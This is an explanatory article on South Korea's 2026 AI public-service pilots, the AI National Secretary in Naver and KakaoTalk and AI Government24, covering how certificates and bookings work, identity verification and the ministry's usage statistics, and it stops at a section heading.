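# South Korea's AI National Secretary: public services by chat in Naver, KakaoTalk and Government24

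## What did South Korea launch in March 2026?

On 9 March 2026, South Korea's Ministry of the Interior and Safety launched two pilot services that let people use public services by typing ordinary sentences. The AI National Secretary runs inside two private apps, Naver and KakaoTalk. Users can get official certificates there and book a public sports hall or a meeting room. AI Government24 runs inside the state's online portal, Government24. At launch, it recommended services that matched a user's question and linked to the application page, but did not issue documents.

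In March 2026, a user of the private messenger KakaoTalk could write "Please issue a resident registration certificate", confirm their identity and receive the certificate. A user of Government24, the government's portal, could write "I've moved house" and get a list of relevant procedures and benefits, with links to the applications, but could not get a certificate by chat. The ministry plans to add document issuing in December 2026, when AI Government24 is due to open in full, according to 김 (2026), in *[하반기 달라지는 것] AI가 정부 서비스 찾아준다…'AI 정부24' 12월 정식 개통*.

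The chat service is called *AI gungmin biseo* in Korean, from *gungmin* (the people of a nation) and *biseo* (secretary). Kakao translates the name as "AI National Secretary", while news outlets have also used "AI National Assistant", "AI citizen secretary" and "AI People's Secretary". Since 2021, the ministry has used the name "National Secretary" for an older service that sends official notices. It also plans to use "AI National Secretary" for a single assistant that will combine several government services from 2027, according to *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 'AI국민비서' 도입* (박, 2026).

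### The ministry, its portal and the two apps

The Ministry of the Interior and Safety is responsible for local administration, resident registration, disaster response and digital government. The OECD's *Assessment and recommendations* describes it as the body that steers digital transformation and coordinates the work across the public sector. That is why one ministry could open a chat service covering documents and facilities that belong to many offices.

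Government24 is the main product of that role. The portal has existed since 2017, according to *韓国における行政手続きデジタル化の取組事例*, a Tokyo Metropolitan Government case study of Korean online procedures. It gathers information on some 70,000 government services, according to the Korean government's official description of the system, *Government24*. The Ministry of the Interior and Safety's *Korea's Digital Government Exhibition Hall* puts the number of services that people can apply for, track and obtain through the portal at only about 1,300.

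It is hard to find the right entry in a catalogue of that size. At a briefing covered by ZDNet Korea's reporter 한 (2026), in *말로 민원 신청하고 서류 발급까지…행안부, 'AI정부24' 연말 고도화*, the ministry acknowledged that people who did not know the exact official name of a procedure or benefit had difficulty searching for it and applying. AI Government24 is meant to make that search easier, while the AI National Secretary is meant to save people from having to go to a government site at all.

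The standard example in the launch coverage is the resident registration certificate. South Koreans register their address with the local authority, and the certificate is an official copy of that record, showing where a person lives and who belongs to the household. Banks, schools and employers often ask for it. The Asia Business Daily's *Just Say "Issue My Certificate" on Naver or Kakao App* (2026) describes a man who has to give one to a financial institution. Before March he would have gone to a community centre or logged in to Government24. The certificate was already available online, and the pilot changed where he could request it and how much he needed to know to do so.

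Naver runs South Korea's best-known search engine, and its app combines search with maps, shopping, payments and local listings. KakaoTalk, made by Kakao, is the country's dominant messaging app. Both reach the vast majority of the population, according to The Asia Business Daily. At a company conference on 14 October 2026, Kakao manager Yoo Yong-ha said KakaoTalk had about 50 million users (정, 2026, *카톡서 "나한테 맞는 복지 혜택 알려줘"⋯카카오 '모두의 AI'로 생활 속 질문 '척척'*). South Korea has a little over 51 million inhabitants. The user figure is Kakao's own and covers the messenger as a whole. All of these users could open the AI National Secretary without installing anything, but the number who have done so may be much lower.

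### Language models and agents

Both pilots use language models, which are AI systems that have learned from very large amounts of text how to interpret requests and write replies. A language model can recognise that "I need proof of my address for the bank" and "issue my resident registration" probably call for the same document. On its own, it only produces text, so it could explain how to get a certificate but could not obtain one.

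An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can carry out steps of a task as well as answer questions. The AI National Secretary connects to systems including the ministry's system for issuing electronic certificates and ShareNuri, the ministry's booking platform for public facilities. The model works out what the user wants and collects any missing details, and the government system then issues the certificate or records the booking.

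Naver built its version on its own language model, HyperCLOVA X, and Kakao used its own model, Kanana. Kakao (2026) says it built the agent with an in-house tool, AI Agent Builder, and added Kanana Safeguard, a guardrail that filters out harmful requests and unsuitable replies. The two versions share a name and a government back end but are separate products, so a fault or an improvement in one may not appear in the other.

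### The alerts service of 2021

The ministry's partnership with Naver and Kakao predates the chat service. On 29 March 2021 the two companies announced the start of National Secretary alerts, which deliver official notices through apps people already use. Buaeri reported in *Naver and Kakao Launch Ministry of the Interior and Safety's 'National Secretary'* that the first notices covered traffic fines, driving licence renewal, training for school bus drivers and older drivers, national scholarship applications and health check-ups. From 1 April people aged 75 and over could also receive the date, place and precautions for their COVID-19 vaccination.

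This service sends messages from the state to citizens. A person signs up and chooses an app. When a date approaches or a decision falls due, the responsible body, such as the police or the health insurer, generates a notice and sends it to the ministry's system, which forwards it to the chosen app. The app returns a delivery result by the same route. The World Bank's *Innovation for Intelligent Public Services*, a slide presentation on the project, describes this process under another English name, the "virtual assistant service for the public". For some traffic penalties, users could proceed from the notice to payment.

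The service grew very quickly because of the pandemic. The ministry had aimed for one million subscriptions by the end of 2021. The government used the alerts to tell people whether they qualified for COVID-19 relief payments and how to apply, and by February 2022 the service had about 14.2 million subscriptions, according to the World Bank presentation. Of the 12.7 million subscribers counted for those relief notices, 58% received them through Toss, a mobile finance app, 26% through KakaoTalk and 14% through Naver. Toss was not among the hosts of the AI pilot five years later.

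The same project also included question-and-answer chatbots featuring the character Guppi (also spelled Goopy or Gubbi). Users chose a subject such as customs, privacy law or forest lodges, asked that subject's chatbot a question, and could email themselves the conversation afterwards. The chatbots gave advice from information prepared for each subject, but did not issue documents. Kakao later took over the character for the new service, whose official KakaoTalk channel is "Guppi, the National Secretary".

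The alerts still run alongside the chat service and have kept growing. In November 2026 the ministry put cumulative membership since 2021 at 19 million, according to *1900만 명 쓰는 국민비서…생활밀착형 행정 알림 19종 확대* (한, 2026). The alert service now sends 130 kinds of notice, including 19 added during 2026, and people can sign up free through 21 mobile apps or the service's website. Recent additions cover food recalls, unpaid school fees, decisions on industrial accident insurance and the expiry of the personal code that South Koreans need to order goods from abroad.

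None of those figures measures use of the AI National Secretary. The 19 million are people who at some point signed up to receive notices, most of them through an arrangement that predates the chat service by years. The two services are easy to confuse because their names are similar, and ZDNet Korea added to the confusion by illustrating its November article on the alerts with a screenshot of Kakao's AI service.

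### The agreement of October 2025

On 27 October 2025 the minister, Yoon Ho-jung, signed an agreement with Naver chief executive Choi Soo-yeon and Kakao chief executive Shina Chung to provide public services through AI agents. The two companies agreed to open a pilot before the end of 2025 under the provisional name AI National Secretary, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver and Kakao Join Hands with Ministry of the Interior and Safety*. The pilot was to issue and submit electronic certificates and book idle public facilities, the same two functions that launched in March 2026.

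Naver already offered more than ten public services, including train tickets and a check for unclaimed tax refunds, Choi said at the signing. It planned to add personalised recommendations and closer links with its other products. Kakao focused more on the underlying technology. The Asia Business Daily's *'AI National Secretary' to Launch on KakaoTalk* reported that Kakao would connect the programming interfaces of various public bodies to its own AI using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking language models to outside tools and data. Kakao was also considering agents for other fields, including local communities.

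The pilot opened almost ten weeks after the companies' target of the end of 2025, and the reason is not clear. Kakao mentioned the October agreement in its launch announcement but did not explain the delay. The Asia Business Daily reported at the launch that the project had involved close consultation with the National Intelligence Service on stronger security measures, but it did not link that work to the delay.

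### The launch, 8 to 10 March 2026

The ministry began with the portal, announcing an overhaul of Government24 (now called Government24+) on 8 March. *New Tech 트렌드(2026년 3월) 정책 소식* (2026), a news digest from the Korea Insurance Development Institute (KIDI), summarises the changes. People could now use 50 more services directly on the portal, such as filing a complaint or looking up a customs code. Another 513, such as family relations certificates from the Supreme Court, stayed on their own sites but no longer required a second login. The ministry also added guides for events such as a birth, a marriage or a move, and a simpler screen for older users.

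The AI search was one part of this renovation, and its pilot began the next day. Some of that week's improvements to the portal, such as the single login, did not depend on a language model. The digest also lists issuing documents by chat as a future step, starting with those in high demand, such as the resident registration certificate and the land register.

On 9 March the ministry held the opening ceremony for the AI National Secretary in Pangyo Techno Valley, a technology district south of Seoul. The minister and both chief executives attended with about 150 members of the public, and Yoon and Choi demonstrated Naver's version. The companies made their own announcements on 10 March, so Lee's DigitalToday report dates the launch to the 10th, but The Asia Business Daily reports that people were using the service from the 9th.

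Naver users reached the service through a button in the "My" tab of the app or a banner in search results for places. KakaoTalk users added the Guppi channel to their chats. Both versions offered about 100 types of electronic certificate and more than 1,200 sports facilities, meeting rooms and similar spaces nationwide.

The Asia Business Daily's *Just Say 'Issue My Certificate'... Kakao Adds Voice Feature* reports that users at first had to move to a separate service to finalise a reservation, although Kakao's launch announcement had promised bookings "from search to reservation in one step". On 14 May 2026, according to the same article, Kakao announced an update that let users complete a booking inside KakaoTalk and speak their requests aloud.

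The next addition, on 17 September 2026, let users of Kakao's version see how much they had paid into the national pension and for how many months, once they had confirmed their identity. *국민연금도 카톡으로 묻고 신청한다…'AI 국민비서' 서비스 확대* (한, 2026) reports that voluntary enrolment, for people not legally required to join, would open at the end of that month. Two more pension services, one for resuming payments and one for help with contributions on a low income, were due to reach other private apps, including Woori Bank's, from December. In September the ministry still counted about 100 certificates and 1,200 facilities in the original catalogue, much the same as on the opening day.

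## How does a chat message become an official certificate or a booking?

After the language model interprets a request such as "issue my resident registration certificate", the ministry's electronic certificate system creates the certificate, puts it in the user's electronic document wallet (a digital store for official papers) and sends it to the bank.

That system is several years older than the chat service. In 2020 the ministry offered 13 types of electronic certificate and planned to reach 100 by the end of the year while connecting more private apps, according to Jo's *Submitting Electronic Certificates When Applying for Bank Credit Loans*. Naver opened its own certificate service in 2022, using the ministry's wallet. It started with 17 types, including the resident registration certificate, and Naver planned to offer 61 by the end of that year, according to Kang's *Get Online Certificates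 and Submit Offline with Just the Naver App*. By 2024 the government system could issue 435 types, and people could apply for 70 of them through private apps such as Naver, KakaoTalk and Toss, according to a catalogue of South Korean public technology, Korea's Smart City Solutions' *Digital Government Certificate Management System*.

About four years before the pilot, a Naver user could therefore already get this certificate on a phone and send it to a bank. The pilot added the chat interface and expanded the list of documents somewhat, to about 100.

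### Choosing the right document

The Asia Business Daily reports that users can open a chat with the service from Naver's "My" tab or KakaoTalk's Guppi channel, and that KakaoTalk has also had an icon for it in the "More" tab since May 2026. Being logged in to Naver or KakaoTalk does not prove a user's identity to the state, so users must pass an identity check before they can get a certificate.

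The language model then has to match the message to one of about 100 documents, some of which are easy to confuse. The resident registration certificate (*deungbon*) covers a household, while the resident registration extract (*chobon*) covers one person, and a bank may require either. Someone who writes only "my resident registration" would need to be asked which one they mean.

Naver's version can explain such differences. Lee reports in DigitalToday that it answers questions about certificate types and fees using AI Briefing, a Naver technology that provides sources with its answers. Kakao's version tells users whether they can get the document before the identity check, according to Kakao's launch announcement. It is unclear whether Kakao's answers come with sources.

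Many people know why they need official documents but not which ones to request. Seoul Shinmun's *"대출 서류 떼줘" 한마디면 AI국민비서가 알아서 척척* (2026) reports that in August 2026 users were pleased at how much easier it had become to get the documents for a *jeonse* loan, which pays for the large deposit that many South Korean tenants put down instead of paying monthly rent. The headline's example is a request for just "loan documents", which suggests that the model can work from a purpose as well as from a document's name. Praise from some users is weak evidence that it does so reliably, and the error rate of both models on this task is unknown.

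A user who notices a misreading can correct it before the government system issues anything. But users may also ask for a document that the chat service does not offer. In 2024, people could not apply through private apps for 365 of the 435 types of certificate the government system could issue, and the chat service, which offers about 100, still leaves out most of the 435. The most useful reply would be a link to Government24, but it is unclear whether either version gives one.

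After the right document is selected, its contents may still need to be chosen. A resident registration certificate can include or leave out items such as earlier addresses and the full registration numbers of household members. Jo's *Resident Registration Certificate and Extract Self-Service Issuance* describes how users of the ministry's self-service kiosks once had to decide on these items one by one. The ministry then introduced a simpler screen at more than 4,200 kiosks, where users only had to select the document's purpose. A fixed list of purposes was enough for this, without a language model.

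According to Lee, the model in Naver's chat checks the information needed to issue the certificate. It is unclear whether the user has to specify each item or the model fills them in based on why the user needs the certificate. The bank may reject a certificate with too little information, and one with too much gives the bank unnecessary details about other household members.

### Checking who is asking

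A resident registration certificate shows where someone lives and with whom, so the system must verify the user's identity before issuing one. The Asia Business Daily's launch report describes "a single authentication", which in Kakao's version comes after the guidance on eligibility and before the certificate. Conventional software can check identity without the language model, because whether a digital credential or a code sent to a phone matches doesn't depend on how the user words the request.

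Kakao's announcement and Lee's report both describe certificates and bookings in some detail, but neither says which forms of identification the AI National Secretary accepts. The best clue is Naver's 2022 service. Kang reports that its users needed only a Naver certificate, the company's own digital credential, and no separate authentication. Like that service, the pilot connects to the ministry's certificate system, so it may accept the same credential. There is less evidence about which forms of identification are accepted in KakaoTalk.

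South Korea has several established ways of proving identity online. In February 2026 the Korea Internet & Security Agency, in *본인확인기관 정기적합성심사 설명회* (2026), listed 19 organisations due for a regular review as identity-verification bodies:

- **Mobile carriers.** SK Telecom, KT and LG U+ can confirm that a phone number belongs to a particular customer, through an app or a text message.
- **Certificate issuers.** Thirteen organisations, seven of them banks, issue digital certificates that a person can use to prove their identity.
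- **i-PIN providers.** Three credit-information companies run i-PIN, an online identifier that people can use in place of their resident registration number.

The agency's 2023 guide, *인증서를 통한 본인확인서비스 이용방법*, covers three kinds of digital certificate: joint, financial and mobile. To get a joint certificate, a person goes to their bank's website, accepts the terms, and enters their name, resident registration number, account number and account password. They then pass a further check, such as an automated phone call. The free version covers ordinary banking, insurance and credit cards. The guide recommends a paid version to people who want to use their certificate everywhere, including for online government services.

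The Naver certificate lets people skip much of this procedure. So part of the convenience attributed to the AI National Secretary in launch coverage comes from an easier identity check, which Naver already had before it added a language model.

The agency's February list includes KakaoBank and Viva Republica, the company behind Toss, but not Naver or Kakao. The list covers organisations due for review in 2026, so Naver and Kakao may still have the same official status. The government's document wallet can accept a credential that isn't valid as general proof of identity on other websites.

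If the identity check fails, the user should not receive the certificate. It is unclear whether the chat then offers another method or stops. The user can still use the older routes, Government24 and the community centre.

### Why mobile ID is still of limited use online

The state's own digital credential, the mobile ID, has the same legal force as a physical identity card. It would be an obvious way to confirm who is requesting an official document by chat, but it is unclear whether the AI National Secretary accepts it. Its use in private online services is still limited.

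Mobile ID has spread quickly for use in person. Four banks (Industrial Bank of Korea, Shinhan, Woori and Hana) began issuing it in their apps on 14 October 2026, according to 이데일리's *모바일신분증 민간 개방 확대…4대 은행 앱에서 14일부터 이용* (2026). That brought the number of participating banks to seven. People can show it at a hospital or when boarding a domestic flight to Jeju, according to 문's *지갑 없이 병원·공항 간다···7대 은행 앱에 '모바일 신분증' 전격 탑재* (2026). Anyone whose physical card has no chip must first scan a QR code at the office that issues the card.

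A decree in force since 28 August 2026 lists the types of mobile ID that the law protects and the safety measures that issuers must take. Each person can have a mobile ID on only one smartphone, which must be registered in their own name, according to 이데일리's *모바일신분증 법적 근거 마련……"본인 명의 스마트폰 1대만 발급"* (2026).

Some online services still require people to confirm their identity by phone when they open an account or carry out a transaction, even if they have a valid state ID on their phone. 박광하 (2026) explained in *"정부가 만든 모바일신분증, 정부 규제에 막혀"* (ZDNet Korea) that they have to use PASS, an app from the mobile carriers, or enter a code from a text message.

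The main obstacle is a code called linking information (CI), which online services use to recognise that two accounts or transactions belong to the same person. A mobile ID can establish who someone is, but the law is unclear about how a service may connect that result to the person's CI. A website that organises its customer records by CI therefore cannot easily replace the phone check with a mobile ID.

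Changing this requires agreement between the Ministry of the Interior and Safety, which is in charge of mobile ID, and the Broadcasting Media Communications Commission, which designates the identity-verification bodies and oversees linking information. *세금으로 만든 모바일 신분증, 부처 칸막이에 막혀 '반쪽' 전락* (김시소, 2026) attributed the delay to this division of responsibility and called the mobile ID "half" an identity card online.

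In July 2026 Kim Young-jin, a Democratic Party lawmaker, proposed an amendment to the Electronic Government Act. It would create a legal basis for checking that a mobile ID is genuine and valid, for handling the personal data involved, and for designating and supervising the organisations that do this. On 17 November the bill was still before the National Assembly's Public Administration and Security Committee.

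The ministry wants the bill to pass. One of its officials told 박광하 that it was contradictory for government rules to hold back an ID the government had issued, and that public convenience should come before each authority's control over its own area. An industry source argued that the technology and legal status of mobile ID were sound, but that private companies lacked the legal basis to verify it. The article quotes nobody from the commission, so it is unclear whether the commission has objections or what they are.

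If the amendment passes, Naver and Kakao could have a clearer basis for accepting mobile ID in their apps, though nothing in the coverage suggests they would have to. 박광하 also reports an assessment that the technology behind mobile ID could later help verify AI agents and what their users have authorised them to do. The pilot is simpler because users confirm their own identity when they ask for a certificate.

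### Issuing and storing the certificate

After the identity check, the request goes to the ministry's electronic certificate system, which connects the office that holds the record, a government distribution centre, the citizen and the organisation that will receive the document. The issuing office creates the certificate as a digital file. The distribution centre, which also manages the wallets, records what each office has issued and where it has gone. The certificate arrives in the citizen's wallet, where they can read it, download it or send it on.

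Korea's Smart City Solutions describes several protections against forgery, including a standard government seal and a timestamp from a ministry centre that verifies electronic documents. The timestamp records when the certificate was created and can be used to check that nobody has changed it since.

The system also uses hashes, short codes that software calculates from the contents of a file. Changing a single digit in an address would produce a different code. In a blockchain, each block of records contains the hash of the block before it, so altering an old record would break the link to the next block and reveal the change.

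Other parts of the system keep the certificate private. A dedicated device generates and protects the encryption keys. The system encrypts the wallet's storage, blocks unauthorised access and logs who has opened what.

The language model has no part in creating the file. If it misunderstands the request, the user may get a genuine certificate of the wrong type. The certificate is much less likely to show an invented address, because the address comes from the issuing office's records. The model could still describe the certificate wrongly in the chat, so the certificate itself is more reliable than the model's description of it.

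A fault at the issuing office or the distribution centre would stop the process even if the chat was still working. It is unclear whether the chat would save the request until the system recovered or make the user start again.

### Getting it to the bank

Naver's version can send the certificate directly to banks and other recipients that have registered in advance, according to Lee. A user whose bank hasn't registered would need to deliver it another way, such as by sending or downloading it from the wallet.

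Kakao demonstrated the whole process at a public-sector AI fair in June 2026. Visitors could book a facility, obtain a certificate, submit it to a government agency and view the certificates in their wallet, according to Edaily's *Kakao to Unveil KakaoTalk-Based 'AI National Secretary' at Public AI Expo* (Lee, 2026). They did this by touching the screen, so at least some of the process may use buttons rather than typed sentences. A company demonstration is good evidence that the steps connect, but it doesn't show how often they work for people using their own phones and accounts.

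The bank receives the certificate in its own electronic document wallet. To open it, the bank's software needs the certificate file, a viewing key, a wallet authentication key and the password for that key. The software then extracts a value it can use to check that the certificate is authentic. Checking paper certificates took recipients extra time.

An electronic certificate also carries its contents as structured data in a format called XML, so the bank's software can copy a name or an address into a loan application without anyone retyping it. *전자문서지갑과 전자증명서를 이용한 비대면 주택담보대출 도입에 관한 연구*, by 최동준 and 김상봉, examined how this could work for online mortgages. It cited findings that 92.8% of people used administrative services to view or obtain documents, and that 37.1% of those documents went to financial companies.

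Their study also described the new functions a bank would have to build in its own app and the server it would need to receive certificates. How smoothly the last step goes therefore depends on the bank as well as on Naver or Kakao. At the time, years before the AI pilot, the ministry forecast that the electronic certificate system would bring benefits worth about 5 trillion won over five years.

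A certificate can pass the authenticity check and still be the wrong document. If a bank asks for the full household certificate and the customer sends an extract, the software can confirm that the extract is genuine, but someone at the bank, or another program, has to notice that it isn't the document the bank asked for. The customer would then have to request the full certificate.

### Booking a tennis court

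A booking starts in the same chat but goes through ShareNuri, the ministry's booking platform. South Korea has roughly 230 cities, counties and urban districts, so the 1,200 or so facilities on offer average about five per area. Someone looking for a tennis court nearby may find few options or none.

The user has to supply more details for a booking than for a certificate: the type of facility, the area, the date and the time. The language model can extract these from an ordinary sentence and prompt the user for any that are missing. But the booking system has to supply the price and availability, such as whether a court is free on Saturday afternoon.

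Lee reports that users of Naver's version can search for a facility, see the available dates and the fee, and make special requests. They can later change or cancel the booking through the same service. Naver has connected the service to Naver Place, its local business listings and reviews, and the assistant recommends nearby restaurants after the booking is complete.

Kakao's version has handled the whole booking inside KakaoTalk only since the May update. It is unclear whether users can also change or cancel a booking there.

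A misunderstanding can do more damage in a booking than in a certificate request. If the model takes "next Saturday" to mean the wrong week, ShareNuri may accept a valid booking for a day when the user cannot come. Nobody else can have that slot until the user notices and cancels. It helps to check the date, time and fee before confirming, even when the conversation seems to have gone well.

The launch coverage reports that users can see the fee, but it doesn't explain how they pay it, whether they get it back after cancelling, or what happens when two people try to book the same slot at once. Kakao's announcement describes an identity check for certificates but doesn't mention one for bookings.

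### How the two versions differ

The two versions use different language models, users find the service in different ways, and each company has built its own features around the shared government systems.

| | Naver | Kakao |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | HyperCLOVA X | Kanana, with Kakao's AI Agent Builder |
| Where to find it | "My" tab, or a banner in place searches | Guppi channel, or the "More" tab since May 2026 |
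| Help with certificates | Answers with sources | Guidance on eligibility |
| Facility bookings | Through ShareNuri and Naver Place, with changes and cancellations | Through ShareNuri, entirely inside the chat since May 2026 |
| Voice requests | Unclear | Since May 2026 |
| National pension records | Unclear | Since September 2026 |

According to published descriptions, Naver's version was more complete than Kakao's at launch, with sourced answers and tools for managing a booking. Kakao has announced more additions since then. Determining which version is more accurate would require testing both on the same requests.

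The voice feature in Kakao's May update should help people who find typing on a phone difficult. It can also introduce errors, because the software has to recognise the words correctly before the language model can interpret them. It is unclear how Kakao's version confirms a spoken request before acting on it.

With the pension service added in September, people who want to join the national pension voluntarily can use Kakao's version to check whether they qualify, see an estimate of their contributions and then apply, according to 한. A mistake in the application could commit them to regular payments, so a clear final confirmation matters more than it does for a certificate.

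More services of this kind may follow. The ministry's Digital Service Opening programme lets private apps offer public services through programming interfaces (APIs), which allow one piece of software to use another. In June 2026 the ministry selected 21 more services for the programme, including mobile health insurance cards and workers' compensation claims, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Mobile Health Insurance Card Issuance and Workers' Compensation Claims Now Available* (2026). An app still has to add each service, and the selected services are not necessarily available through the AI National Secretary.

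At the launch, Kakao promised to sell tickets for KTX and SRT, South Korea's high-speed trains, through its assistant, but these sales remain unconfirmed. 한's account of the service in September covers certificates, facility bookings, voice and pensions but does not mention train tickets. Naver's app already sells train tickets, but as a separate service.

Naver planned to connect its version to AI Tab, a broader assistant due in the first half of 2026, to offer public services suited to a user's situation. It is unclear whether it has done so.

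## What does the assistant inside Government24 do, and how have people used it?

AI Government24 leads users to the right application page, where they fill in the form as usual. The ministry counted 30.46 million queries in roughly the first three months. Only about 7% of them were natural sentences, the kind of question the service was meant to make possible, and the rest were keyword searches.

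### Finding a service without its official name

Government24's old search suited people who already knew what to look for. Someone who had lost a passport had to search for the procedure's official name, "passport reissue", according to 남's report from a public-sector AI fair near Seoul in June, *AI 민원부터 AI 순찰차·재해복구까지…미래 행정기술 총출동* (2026). With AI Government24, the same person can type "I lost my passport" and go straight to the relevant service.

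Everyday and official terms for the same event can have no words in common. In the ministry's standard example, a user writes "I've moved". The ordinary Korean word for moving house is *isa*, but the procedure for registering a new address is called *jeonip singo*, roughly "report of moving in". A search that only matches words would miss the connection, but a language model can link the two terms.

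The service links to the application pages and tells users which steps to take and which documents they will need, according to Digital Today. The application page alone may not be much help to someone who has never heard of the procedure.

Benefits are harder to search for than certificates because people may not know that a benefit exists. At a briefing on 30 June 2026, the ministry described a message from a 70-year-old who lived alone and asked what help the government offered, but misspelled the Korean word for "benefits". 한 reported for ZDNet Korea that AI Government24 still recommended a care service for older people and a programme that helps them find work, with links to apply.

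A keyword search would have had little to match in that message, because the person named no programme and misspelled the most important word. The useful information was the person's age and living situation, so the language model had to look for services aimed at people who met those conditions.

The pilot also carries information over from one question to the next. In the ministry's example, a user asked about support during pregnancy and then about help with the cost of fertility treatment. The second answer took the earlier conversation into account, so the user did not have to explain everything again.

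These examples are good evidence that the service can handle a misspelling or a follow-up question. Because the ministry chose them, they are weak evidence of how often it does. A recommendation also doesn't mean that the person qualifies. The 70-year-old would still have to apply, and the office in charge of the benefit would decide.

### Connecting 325 organisations

To recommend a service, AI Government24 needs reliable information about what the service is for, who can apply, which documents they need and where the application page is. Much of this information comes from outside the ministry. According to Digital Today, the ministry is connecting AI Government24 to the services of 325 bodies, including central ministries, local governments and public institutions.

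The ministry is also working to release the information as standardised data and through programming interfaces, so that language models can use it. If one district says a benefit is for "senior citizens" and another gives a minimum age of 65, a person can probably guess that they mean similar groups. Software can compare the two more reliably if the data is standardised, with both districts entering the minimum age in the same field.

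This work was still going on in mid-2026. At the June briefing, the ministry announced that it would do more to standardise data across ministries, partly to reduce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements from a language model. Better data would also help reduce errors caused by outdated entries. If a local office changes a deadline without updating its entry, the model may repeat the old date from the official data.

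The ministry therefore depends on other bodies to keep AI Government24 accurate. Digital Today warned that bureaucracy and differences between ministries might make cooperation difficult. Lim Moon-young, vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, which leads the government's wider AI plan, told the outlet that many items in the plan set deadlines and force the ministries named in them to cooperate. Deadlines may get ministries to connect their services, but the offices that write the thousands of descriptions will still have to keep them up to date afterwards.

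A link in the chat may also lead to one of the 513 services that stayed on their own sites after the March overhaul. In that case, the organisation that runs the site handles the application, not Government24.

### When the service gives no answer

AI Government24 checks how well a question matches the government's data on official procedures and public services, and is designed to give no answer if the match is poor. This should prevent some obvious mistakes, such as inventing a benefit when a user asks about one that doesn't exist.

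It is unclear how the service measures a match or how close the match has to be. Systems of this kind often turn the question and each official description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculate how similar the lists are. They decline to answer if no description reaches a minimum score set by the designers.

Raising the minimum score would reduce the number of poor recommendations, but the service would turn away more people whose questions it could have answered. People who describe their situation vaguely or unusually would be the most likely to be turned away, and they also have the most to gain from a search that doesn't require official terms.

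The assistant can give a wrong answer even when a question closely matches a benefit's description. For example, two benefits for older people living alone may have very similar descriptions but different income limits. If someone who qualifies for only one doesn't mention their income, their question could closely match both. A rule against answering poorly matched questions wouldn't prevent this error, so the service would need to ask about income or tell the user to check the limits.

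The ministry's reported results do not include the share of queries that went unanswered, which would help show how strict the rule is. AI Government24 also has a guardrail, so a user may get no answer for reasons unrelated to the data.

### The results of June 2026

The ministry's figures cover about three months from 9 March 2026. The right-hand column below is a rough conversion, and the daily averages assume 92 days.

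| Measure | Ministry's figure | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative users | 28.48 million | 310,000 a day |
| Queries | 30.46 million | 330,000 a day, or 1.07 per counted user |
| Keyword searches | 93% of queries | 28.3 million |
| Natural sentences | 7% of queries | 2.1 million |
| Natural sentences, teenagers and younger | 10.8% | About 1 query in 9 |
| Natural sentences, people aged 60 and over | 8.7% | About 1 query in 11 |
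| Recommendations followed to the application stage | 54.9% | Unclear |
| Users who left while waiting for a response | 18.7% | 5.3 million counted users |

Hwang Gyu-cheol, who heads the ministry's AI government office, told the briefing that AI Government24 was the government AI service people used most. That may well be true, but it is much harder to tell from the figures how many people used it, or how many of them wanted an AI service.

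### How many people were there?

If each of the 28.48 million users was a different person, about 56% of South Korea's population used the pilot within three months. If each of them also made at least one query, only 1.98 million queries were second or later ones, so at least 26.5 million people made exactly one query.

That would be unusual on a government portal, because people often reword a search when the first attempt fails, and someone who moves house or has a baby may need several services within a few weeks.

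The total makes more sense as a count of visits, or of each day's users added together. Someone who searched on four different days would count as four users. If the average person visited five times, 28.48 million would represent about 5.7 million people, but the true average is unknown. It is also unclear which method the ministry used, since the Korean reports' term, "cumulative users", could refer to any of these.

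It is also unclear whether the totals include ordinary searches on the portal. 남 reported that by late June, Government24 was showing AI results and keyword results together. If a single search produces both, someone who types "passport reissue" may trigger an AI query without meaning to use AI.

That explanation fits the very large total, the high share of keywords, and the fact that most counted users made only one query. But the ministry also measured how many people left while waiting for an AI response, so it could apparently separate at least some AI use from other portal activity. It could settle the question by publishing how many people deliberately opened the AI service or typed a follow-up question into it.

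Until then, it is safer to treat 30.46 million as the number of queries the ministry attributed to AI Government24 and not to describe the 28.48 million as people. The low number of queries per user also suggests that long conversations were rare. On the assumption above, second and later questions made up at most 6.5% of all queries.

### Mostly a search box

The ministry said the keyword searches centred on the names of procedures, so most users seem to have known at least roughly what they wanted. The service was meant to help people who didn't know a procedure's official name, and they may have been a small minority of the portal's users.

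There are other possible explanations. People are used to typing a few words into search engines, and they may do the same in any box that looks like a search box. Some may not have noticed that they could write a sentence. People who don't know what a benefit is called may also be less likely to visit Government24. If so, a better search on the portal would not reach them.

Of the two main reports of the briefing, 한 gives the 93% as a share of queries, while 최 (2026), in *"등본 줘" 말 한마디면 끝…대화만으로 민원 해결하는 'AI 에이전트' 도입*, gives it as a share of users. The remaining 7% is about 2.1 million queries or 2 million counted users, a small difference because there were only 1.07 queries per counted user. The share of queries is the more natural reading, since one user can type both keywords and sentences.

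That 7% is still about 23,000 questions a day on average. Many of the people asking them may have found something the old search would have missed. But the 2.1 million sentences are a better measure of demand for the new way of searching than the headline total of 30.46 million.

The youngest and oldest users were more likely to write in natural sentences. The ministry said this was because they were less familiar with administrative terms or preferred to explain the context. That is plausible for a teenager applying for a first official document and for an older person who finds the portal's categories confusing. Teenagers may also write this way because they are used to chatbots.

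The differences are modest, since around nine in ten queries from both groups were keyword searches. The size of each group is unknown, and so is how the ministry determined users' ages. If it relied on logged-in accounts, the age figures may leave out people who searched without logging in.

### Reaching the application page

According to the ministry, 54.9% of the services the AI recommended led to the application stage. The ministry took this as evidence that the AI was connecting people to administrative procedures as well as giving them information.

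People who reach an application page may not finish applying. They may lack a document, fail the identity check, decide to apply later or discover that they don't qualify. To find out whether the service helps people get what they need, the ministry would have to count completed applications and, for benefits, approvals.

It is also unclear whether the 54.9% covers everyone who asked a question or only those who waited for the response. If it covers everyone, about 55 of every 100 people who ask a question reach an application page. If it covers only those who waited, the number is about 45, because 18.7% leave before the response arrives. Questions that the service declined to answer could reduce that number further.

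We can also learn very little from the figure about natural sentences, because so many queries were keyword searches. Suppose that 7% of the recommendations came from sentences, the same share as for queries. The published average would be the same if all of those recommendations led to an application page and 51.5% of the keyword ones did, or if none of them did and 59% of the keyword ones did.

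Neither extreme is likely, but the calculation shows why the ministry should report the two kinds of query separately. The old search could also have helped a person who types "resident registration certificate" and opens the corresponding page. The language model makes more of a difference when someone types "I've moved" and opens the correct form.

The ministry's reported results also include no figure from before March, so it is unclear how much of an improvement 54.9% would be. It would be a small one if 50% of ordinary searches already led to an application page, but a large one if only 30% did.

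### Leaving after six seconds

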